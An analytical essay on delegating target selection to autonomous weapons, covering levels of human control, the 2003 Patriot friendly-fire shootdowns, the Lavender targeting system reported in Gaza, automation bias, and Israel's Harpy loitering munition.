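# Delegating target selection and attack to autonomous weapons

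## What a commander hands over when a weapon selects its own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it, for example by launching it or changing its mode. Examples include shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, missiles that search an area for a type of target, and a few kinds of sea mine. Most drones are not autonomous weapons, because a crew flies them remotely and controls every use of their weapons.

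Armed forces have automated parts of an attack since the Second World War, when Germany introduced a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) found that at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defensive systems that can pick out and shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft while a human watches. They found very few weapons that did the same with nobody watching. That has begun to change. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target, and let them strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. States have discussed limits on such weapons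 in Geneva since 2014. They dispute the definition, among other things, though the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, both use definitions close to the one above.

### The steps of an attack

In an attack on a single enemy vehicle or aircraft, a person or machine has to find the target, identify it, select it from among the other objects in view, decide to attack it, fire, and stop the attack if circumstances change. Scharre and Horowitz also list tracking, aiming, prioritizing targets and timing the detonation, but these six steps are enough to show how weapons differ.

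| Step | Rifle | Homing missile fired at one aircraft | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Soldier | Radar; the pilot reads the display | Crew, through a camera | Machine |
| Identify | Soldier | Pilot, from radar and other data | Crew | Machine, by comparing sensor readings with a target profile |
| Select | Soldier | Pilot | Crew | Machine |
| Decide | Soldier | Pilot | Crew | Machine, within limits that humans set earlier |
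| Fire | Soldier | Pilot launches, missile steers itself | Crew | Machine |
| Stop | Soldier, until the shot | Pilot, until launch; later only if the missile has a data link | Crew, until release | A human, if one is watching and has the means and the time |

Missiles cause the most confusion because so much of their work is automatic. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees it, even on a screen. A computer reports a contact, and the pilot uses its altitude, speed, identification signals and the general situation to decide whether to attack. Some missiles then fly to a point in space, switch on a seeker and home in on whatever fits their parameters, and the pilot cannot call them back. Scharre and Horowitz still treat the pilot as the one who chose the target, because the pilot times and directs the launch so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's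 view when it switches on.

An autonomous weapon also takes over the steps in the middle of the table, which matter most here. The point of delegation is the moment after which the machine, rather than a human, selects which target to attack and when. For a missile that searches for its own targets, this moment is normally the launch. For a gun on a warship, it is when a crew member switches the gun to automatic. Launching the pilot's homing missile is also irreversible, but it delegates only the steering, because the pilot has already chosen which aircraft to attack.

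### A particular target or a category of targets

To select and engage a target is to pick out a particular object or person to attack and to use force against it. Two weapons that use homing torpedoes show the difference between selecting a target and only steering towards one. The Zaunkönig (Wren), a German torpedo of the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres and then used two underwater microphones to steer towards a propeller. The submarine crew found an enemy ship before launching the torpedo at it, and the microphones only corrected the aim. An encapsulated torpedo mine, a type that Russia and China had in service in 2015, waits in the water until a passing ship sets it off, then opens and releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. The people who laid the mine chose a place and a kind of target but not the particular ship, and they may learn which ship it was only afterwards,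 if at all.

The weapon needs a description of the kind of target in a form that its sensors can use. This description, called the target profile, is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal or the image of a fuel tank. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a statement to the Geneva talks, describes it as a "generalized approximation of a type of target". A profile can therefore fit things that its makers did not have in mind, and a commander who approves one approves attacks on everything that matches it in the area while the weapon is active. In its position paper, the ICRC (2026) concludes that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. Peter Maurer, speaking as the ICRC's president, said that such weapons "fire themselves when triggered by their environment".

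Scharre and Horowitz proposed dropping the word "autonomous" and calling the two types of weapon "human-targeted" and "self-targeted". These names are clearer, but they did not catch on. Scharre and Horowitz also based their definitions on what a human has or has not decided, to avoid arguing over whether a machine can decide anything.

Some cases fall between the two. The British Brimstone missile can attack in a salvo, with the missiles coordinating so that no two hit the same vehicle. If the order is to destroy one specific line of tanks, the person who launches the salvo has chosen the targets, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But Brimstone can also search for targets inside a "kill box", an area that the operator marks out. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, call this a borderline case but conclude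 that the weapon chooses the targets. They accept that the missile cannot loiter, so an operator would waste it without good reason to believe that the box contains valid targets, but they hold that believing this is not the same as choosing them. Scharre and Horowitz lean towards saying that the user chooses the targets when a weapon has a short flight time, because such a weapon is useless unless the user knows of a specific group of vehicles to attack. An early Brimstone that worked only in the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target by laser.

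The blurred line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is mostly a matter of search area and time, and a commander can know both before launch. A missile confined to an area the size of a car park for one minute has little left to decide, while the same missile with hours of fuel and a whole province to search would decide nearly everything. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, therefore goes too far in concluding from the blurring that the line is becoming a distinction without a difference.

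### The command relationship

Before activation, humans set operating limits on where and when the weapon may operate, what types of target it may attack and how many attacks it may make. The command relationship is the division of decisions between commander, operator and machine, including who sets these limits and who may start, limit, override or stop an attack. In a simple arrangement, a commander sets the limits, an operator activates the weapon, the same operator or another one monitors it, and one of them has the authority to call off the attack. One person can hold all these roles, or they can be split between people in different countries, and some may not be assigned to anyone.

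Before a commander uses an autonomous weapon, other people have already narrowed the commander's choices. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, describes four "layers of control" around such a weapon. Political leaders decide whether to fight with autonomous weapons. Procurement officials review a weapon and approve it for particular situations. Developers determine how it will recognise targets and civilians, and the forces in the field decide how to use it in an attack. A commander in this last layer may be able to shrink the search area but have no say in what the software classifies as a tank.

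Military writers usually describe the relationship between human and machine by where the human stands in relation to a "loop". A human is in the loop if the machine stops and waits for approval, on the loop if the machine proceeds while the human watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if the human cannot intervene. Navies and armies adopted the middle arrangement, supervised autonomy, for missile defence because a human has no time to approve each shot. For the same reason, the supervisor may be unable to prevent a wrong one. But the supervisor can shut the system down before it goes on to the next target, as Scharre and Horowitz point out. The crew usually sit beside the weapon and can disable the hardware by hand if the software fails, whereas a supervisor a thousand kilometres away depends on a radio link.

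### Five levels of control

A finer scale comes from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that has pressed for limits on these weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted it, and in their version human control decreases from the first level to the fifth:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack. A soldier with a rifle is at this level, and so, on their reading, is a pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft already picked out.
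2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them. An operator might see five vehicles marked on a screen and pick one.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve before the attack. Some sources describe the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North, as working in this way; others credit it with a mode that needs no approval.
4. A program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can override it. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, is the standard example.
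5. A program selects and attacks, with no further human involvement, on the basis of goals that humans set at planning or activation. A loitering munition that dives onto the first radar to match its profile, with nobody watching, belongs here.

The revised scale differs from Sharkey's wording at the bottom. In Sharkey (2018), *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the human at level four has only a restricted time to veto, and at level five the attack begins "without human involvement". The revised fifth level is more accurate, since somebody always sets the goals and activates the weapon. The revised fourth level describes the weapons it covers more favorably, because it mentions the power to override but omits the shortage of time, which is Sharkey's main reason for rejecting this form of control.

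They also differ on the first level. Sharkey's requires a human who knows the situation in the target area at the moment of attack, can react to changes and can quickly break the attack off. A missile that nobody can recall fails that test, yet Amoroso and Tamburrini rank it at level one because a human chose its target. "Level one" can therefore refer to a human's choice of target or to a human's power to stop the attack. The scale works well as a shorthand for who selects the target, but it doesn't show how long the human had, how good the data were, or how much an earlier choice of target profile had already settled.

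### Three dimensions of autonomy

A US defence advisory board gave up on "levels of autonomy" in 2012. Scharre and Horowitz offered a replacement that distinguishes at least three things people mean by "autonomy". Each can vary while the others stay the same, so a single scale can't capture them all.

The command relationship, described above, is one dimension of autonomy. Another is the complexity of the machine. Engineers tend to call a device "automatic" when its response is simple and mechanical, as in a tripwire, "automated" when it follows more elaborate rules, and "autonomous" when it learns or directs itself in ways that nobody could determine by reading its code. These categories have no clear borders, and people disagree about where a given machine belongs. The last dimension is the type of decision the machine takes over. A self-driving car may handle the whole journey while the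 passenger still chooses the destination, so calling the car autonomous without naming the task tells a listener very little.

Scharre and Horowitz compare a landmine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch and run without a human once someone has set them. They hardly differ in complexity or in how a human controls them, but the toaster browns bread while the mine kills whoever steps on it. A thermostat that learns a household's habits is far more sophisticated than a mine, yet the worst it is likely to do is leave a room cold.

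A weapon's technical complexity is a poor guide to how much a commander has delegated. The sensor and software in a loitering munition need not be more advanced than those in an ordinary homing missile, and an engineer comparing the two circuit boards might find nothing that marks one as autonomous. The weapons differ in how long they fly, how large an area they search and how they are used. A military can also add a great deal of artificial intelligence to a missile without handing over the choice of target, for instance to make sure that it hits the tank a gunner picked and not the truck beside it. Better target recognition may even give the gunner more control over the result. Complexity still matters because it makes a system harder to predict and test.

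### Where the decision goes

*Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (McFarland, 2016) argues that when a weapon selects its own targets, control of the decision and responsibility for it shift from the soldiers who used to make it towards the people who develop the system and those who deploy it. They do not shift to the machine, which is not a subject of the law and takes on no duties. McFarland says the machine "decides" only in the sense that a computer starts an action according to its program, without an operator's command. Legal difficulty arises when that program covers decisions that the law regulates, such as whether an object is a lawful target. McFarland adds that the law of armed conflict may be able to regulate the altered relationship between soldiers, developers and those who deploy the system only up to a point.

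Bode doubts that a decision can be handed over in this way. Drawing on studies of technology in society, Bode treats agency, the capacity to choose and act, as arising between people and machines when they work together. The software reflects the programmers' choices and the work of the people who labelled its training data, and it in turn changes what the operator notices and trusts. On this view, a human at the end of the process may be "ornamental", reassuring but with little effect on the outcome, and it makes little sense to look for control only there.

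Suppose a weapon strikes a farm lorry because the lorry resembles a rocket launcher. McFarland's approach traces the strike to the engineers who decided how much resemblance was enough and to the officer who sent the weapon into farming country. Bode's approach would add the choice of training images, the layout of the screen and an operator's habit of accepting what it shows. Bode's approach explains more fully how such mistakes happen, but it is less useful to a court, which needs a person and an act. If agency is spread over everyone, there is some risk that it will be attributed to no one. Hughes's layers offer a way to keep both the fuller explanation and the identifiable person, because many people shape the attack but each layer has someone in charge who made identifiable decisions. However wide the network, someone activated the weapon at a particular time with particular information.

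For that reason, three questions are worth asking about any attack. The first is when a human made the last decision, which may be earlier than the last human act. Saxon describes fighter pilots on missions against pre-selected targets who check that their bombs contain the right coordinates and then drop them. The officers who approved the mission had already made the judgement about the target. The second question is what the person who made the last decision knew. An officer may have seen the building that a bomb will hit, or may have known only that enemy radars were somewhere in a valley. Even good information can go out of date before the weapon strikes, since a cruise missile can be in the air for several hours.

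Delegating target selection can also make a strike harder to investigate. When a person has chosen a particular target, an investigator can compare the order with the wreckage to see whether the weapon hit the intended target. But if the order specifies only an area and a target profile, almost any strike inside the area may look consistent with it. The sensor reading that matched the profile would explain the strike, but a munition that destroys itself on impact also destroys the reading, unless it has already transmitted the data.

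## Patriot in 2003 and target lists in Gaza: humans who only approve or object

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have supervised weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, with trained crews at the controls. Two decades later, Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza described approving air strikes on people selected by a computer program called Lavender. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each name. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not carry out attacks. Like the Patriot crews, however, the officers could refuse an attack but had little to go on except the machine's output.

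### How Patriot and Phalanx classify a target

Patriot consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers, and its missiles can hit aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. The radar turns each object in the sky into a track, a running record of its position and movement. A computer compares the track with stored criteria for each kind of threat, which serve as Patriot's target profiles. The operator sees the result as a symbol on a screen. The comparison includes identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A missing answer counts towards a hostile classification, though the transponder may simply have failed.

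The crew's next step depends on the mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defence, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The difference matters most when the operator is confused or a few seconds late, because if the operator does nothing, the target gets through in semi-automatic mode but is destroyed in automatic mode.

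Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it gives a crew few chances to influence an engagement already under way. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for a human to control each step. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect.

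According to the US Navy's description, which Saxon quotes, the shipboard gun Phalanx automatically searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, and checks whether it has destroyed them. A broad target profile does less harm in Phalanx than in Patriot because Phalanx protects only its own ship and the surrounding area, and few friendly objects fly straight at a warship at missile speed. Patriot covers a large area, which in 2003 included the routes coalition aircraft took home.

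### Twenty seconds for everything

A missile that the radar detects at 20 kilometres, closing at 1,000 metres per second, arrives in 20 seconds. Into those seconds the defenders must fit the work of the radar and computer, the flight of the interceptor and any human objection. The human's share is what remains:

time for a human = (D − R) / v − R / u − m

Here D is the distance at detection, R the distance at which the interceptor must meet the missile, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's speed and m the time the machine takes to form and classify a track. Suppose the interception must happen 2 kilometres out, the interceptor also averages 1,000 metres per second, and the machine takes 4 seconds. The missile reaches the meeting point in 18 seconds. Subtracting 2 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 4 for the machine leaves the operator 12 seconds, or 3 per missile if four arrive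 together. If the radar detects a single missile at 10 kilometres instead of 20, the operator has only 2 seconds, because the interceptor's flight and the machine's processing still take 6.

In 12 seconds a person can read a symbol and press a button, but is unlikely to have time to call headquarters about a doubtful track and get an answer. The operator can therefore object only on the basis of what they already knew when the track appeared. This shortage of time is the best argument for automatic mode, and Hawley accepts it for attacks by large numbers of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who insisted on deciding each shot. But it does not explain the first shootdown of 2003, in which the crew had about a minute.

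### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings.

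The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading directly for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The track now met all the classification criteria, the rules of engagement let the battery defend itself, and the crew launched.

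Engineers had written the computer's criteria very broadly, to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had passed its check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power supply failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered a query in either code.

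Most of the information that could have made the crew doubt the symbol was outside the control station. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no full picture of the aircraft around them. The board describes the battery as "operating autonomously", but it means that the crew were working largely cut off from headquarters, and on its account humans decided to fire.

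The crew's training had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. American investigators decided that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). That may be fair to the crew, but it means the procedures allowed a friendly aircraft to be targeted without anyone breaking a rule.

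### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, by Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know they were in this mode or forgot under pressure. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic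 missile, and the impact killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command gave a different version, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, one battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and judged that the missile was coming at it. Each report made the others more credible, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

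The versions disagree on whether the track came from the aircraft or from interference, and on whether anyone meant to fire. The second disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because with the batteries in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to launch, and a summary could easily record it as one. Unlike Central Command's summary, Hawley's account explains how operators confused an aircraft with a much faster missile. But he published it nearly fourteen years later, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

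If Hawley is right, the safeguard that commanders added after the first accident helped cause the second. It meant that crews handed the decision to fire to the system by readying the launchers rather than by choosing its mode, and the person who gave the order to ready them did not realise this. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

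### What the numbers show and what the Army changed

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Including the two friendly aircraft it shot down, 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly targets. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights.

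Both figures are correct, and they differ because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The board put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even if a classifier is almost always right about friendly aircraft, a noticeable share of the targets it identifies will be friendly. A crew that trusts the symbol because it has rarely been wrong is relying on the error rate per flight, but the error rate per engagement is the relevant one when they decide whether to fire.

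The board traced the losses to poor IFF, weak links between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would need new software, displays and training. The British asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

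The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, he notes, no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

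### Lavender

In Gaza the time pressure came from a decision to target many more people. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after lengthy cross-checking of the evidence about each one. It then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, but it had no ready list of the junior members.

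According to the officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known militants, and it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those people. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could count toward the score. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and at its peak Lavender's list held as many as 37,000 people. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a listed person entered the family home.

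About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They found that Lavender had correctly identified links to Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then let officers adopt its output without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he listened only to confirm that the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. This took him 20 seconds, and he did it dozens of times a day.

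An error rate of 10 percent on a list of 37,000 means 3,700 people. If the sample held 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The threshold is a larger source of uncertainty, because officers lowered it on days when they ran short of targets, and a 90 percent accuracy rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. B. said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative also brought in police and civil defence workers.

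The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in its *Response as Sent to the Guardian*. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the tool as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess expected civilian harm case by case.

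Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, likewise noted that outsiders lack access to the army's systems, though it found the evidence more consistent with a search for speed than for accuracy. The timing is also unclear. One officer said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, while others dated the blanket approval of Lavender's list to about the second week. The practice may therefore have been shorter or less orderly than one would infer from the headline numbers.

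Still, part of the denial is hard to accept. In 2023 the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an army intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He spoke of ranking the results and setting a threshold, which matches what the officers described, and said that the army had used the tool in 2021. He also insisted that people make the final decisions. The two accounts of the review may not conflict, since the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observed that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact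 approximations.

### Whether the officers still selected the targets

Formally, Lavender sits at level three of the five-level scale of control, where a program selects and a human must approve. That is more control than the crew of a Patriot in automatic mode has. But the approval may not have amounted to a choice. By B.'s account, if the program had put a different man's name in the same place on the list, the officer would have heard a male voice and approved him too. The officer's check could reveal that a woman was using the phone, but not that a militant had given it to his son or brother, which B. called the most common kind of error.

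| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Lavender, as the officers described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine supplied | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile | The track of a ballistic missile | A name with a score above the threshold |
| What a human checked | IFF | Reports from other stations, in Central Command's version | Whether the target was male |
| What started the attack | The crew's launch | An order to ready the launchers, or to launch | An officer's approval |
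| What might have exposed the error | A wider air picture, or a short delay | Awareness of the mode, or of radar interference | The intelligence behind the score |

If the officers' account is accurate, the army had delegated the selection of junior targets to the program, even though a human authorised every strike. But commanders decided to bomb people at home, and officers reported limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the early weeks. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. These human decisions probably determined how many civilians died at least as much as the software did.

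B.'s answer to his critics was that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in the unit had lost somebody. His argument has some merit, because grief and anger do distort judgment. But it supports using the score to check an officer's decision, whereas the army reportedly stopped requiring officers to check the score. Bode also notes that the outputs of such tools lack the context needed to make sense of human behaviour. For example, a man may change his phone every few months because he is hiding or because he is living through a war.

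### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the usual explanation for failures like these. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI could therefore lead an operator to rely on it too much, if the course instils confidence without much understanding.

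Findings about the public may not apply to soldiers, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares future officers at the US Military Academy at West Point with civilians of similar age and education. Both groups do a hypothetical military identification task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The human analyst is an important control because people may defer to any confident adviser, in which case replacing the algorithm with a colleague would not help. The paper also notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings.

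Neither design comes close to the conditions of a real control station. Bode, citing Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), says that people defer to machines more under pressure and stress, and a survey question creates little of either. This kind of experiment also does not reproduce the boredom. The general who asked for a study of the 2003 shootdowns described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

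Automation bias also explains less of the two cases than people tend to assume. It means accepting a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little other evidence. Their one independent check, the IFF query, agreed with the symbol. In Gaza, some officers may have trusted Lavender too much, but they said the army had told them to treat its output much like an order. Officers who followed that instruction were obeying a policy, which training against bias would not change.

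*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the United States is using AI decision-support systems in its 2026 war against Iran to get information to commanders faster and speed up targeting. A second military is therefore now using such tools in a major war. This does not show that the tools produce lists like Lavender's, or how long anyone examines a target before approving it.

### Whether training, better displays and more time would help

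Defenders of supervised autonomy can reply that these were failures of preparation, and that an army that fixed the Patriot crews' poor training, bad displays and broken communications would get real judgment from its operators. The record since 2003 supports part of this. Instructors now use cases like those of 2003 to teach Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to query a classification, and the Army has added oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened training substantially and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. The same sorts of errors recurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

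Hawley does not blame the training syllabus alone. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within seconds, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. He calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He does name organisations that stay alert in dangerous work, including air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier flight decks. Patriot units were not that kind of organisation in 2003, and in his view they still were not in 2017.

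Better displays look more promising, at least for the F/A-18. A warning on the tactical director's screen that readying a launcher would fire it might have been enough, without relying on anyone's vigilance. For the Tornado, a data link to headquarters would probably have helped more than another month of drills. Extra time would also have helped that Patriot crew, because the aircraft was about to change course, which would have given the computer new evidence. Extra time is much less useful when the operator gets no new information.

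In Gaza, the short review time was mostly a matter of choice. Three dozen approvals at 20 seconds each take 12 minutes of an officer's day. The army's own check of several hundred names suggests that its analysts could find Lavender's mistakes when asked to look. A hundred analysts working eight-hour shifts could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in a little over six weeks. One officer who defended the practice said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

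## Harpy: a weapon whose last human decision is the launch

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that destroys the radars of air-defence batteries. A crew launches it from a truck or ship towards an area where they expect such radars. It circles there and dives on a radar whose signal matches its target profile. The last human decision, as Saxon writes, is to launch, and it involves no judgement about a particular target. By contrast, a Patriot crew could at least object to a shot, and the officers in Gaza had to approve each name.

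### How Harpy finds a radar

Israel had great success against air defences in its 1982 war in Lebanon, using anti-radiation missiles together with decoy drones. Harpy grew out of that experience, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). A radar crew can sometimes escape an ordinary anti-radiation missile by switching off the radar until the missile has passed. This works less well against Harpy, which can stay overhead for hours. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) reports that Harpy breaks off its attack and returns to circling if the radar goes silent. The crew must then either leave the radar off or risk destruction, and either outcome helps an air force that wants to fly past.

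Before launch, the crew program a route, an area to circle in and the radio frequencies to look for. When the weapon reaches the area, it switches on its seeker and compares incoming signals with the stored ones. A later version, Harpy NG, can also store target priorities and go on to secondary targets if it does not find the preferred ones. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target.

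The crew therefore know the area, the kind of signal and roughly how long the search can last. They may also have intelligence about a particular battery, but the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises that they can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. The seeker later determines which radar to attack, where and when. The enemy's radar operator chooses when to transmit, and so may have more influence over when the strike happens than the person who launched the weapon.

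Some facts about a target's surroundings never reach anyone on the attacking side. The only sensor Watts and Bode list for the original Harpy is a radio-frequency seeker, which would get the same reading from a radar in an empty field as from the same radar beside a clinic.

### Which models have a human in the loop

In an April 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, listed Harpy among robotic systems in use "with various degrees of autonomy and lethality". In the same paragraph he wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. Yet Harpy, as he described it, seems to fit his definition of such robots, which was the usual one for an autonomous weapon. He did not explain why he excluded it, but he may have regarded it as merely automatic, since he reserved "autonomous" for machines that can work in open and unpredictable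 surroundings.

In a June 2015 email, however, IAI told Saxon that target acquisition always had a "man-in-the-loop" and that none of its current systems had a loitering mode. Saxon took this to cover both Harpy and its successor, which he calls "Harpon", apparently meaning Harop. He also quoted IAI's own promotional material, which describes Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously.

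The company's current brochures make the same distinction between models. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), which seems to describe the NG version, calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent". IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a camera-equipped munition that a remote operator supervises and can order to abort. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller weapon with both a camera and a radar seeker. IAI was referring to this smaller model when it promised operators "control up to the last moment", as quoted in Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

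| Model | Sensor | Control, according to IAI | Control, according to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar seeker | Fully autonomous | Autonomous only (SIPRI) |
| Harpy NG | Radar seeker covering more frequencies | Fully autonomous | Autonomous or with a human in the loop (SIPRI) |
| Harop | Day and infrared cameras | A human supervises and can abort | Both modes, the autonomous one apparently only against air defences (SIPRI) |
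| Mini Harpy | Cameras and radar seeker | Either mode, as an option | Reportedly autonomous against radars, with a human guiding camera attacks (Watts and Bode) |

For the original Harpy, the advertising is better evidence than the email. It has been consistent for at least a decade, it matches SIPRI's survey, and a buyer would soon notice if it were false. The email fairly describes how Harop normally works. It could be true of Harpy if "target acquisition" includes choosing the area and the frequencies before launch, but by that definition a minefield also has a human in the loop. It could also refer to Harpys with a data link, which IAI developed so that an operator could designate targets remotely. Watts and Bode caution that public sources cannot show which features armies have fielded, or under what rules of engagement.

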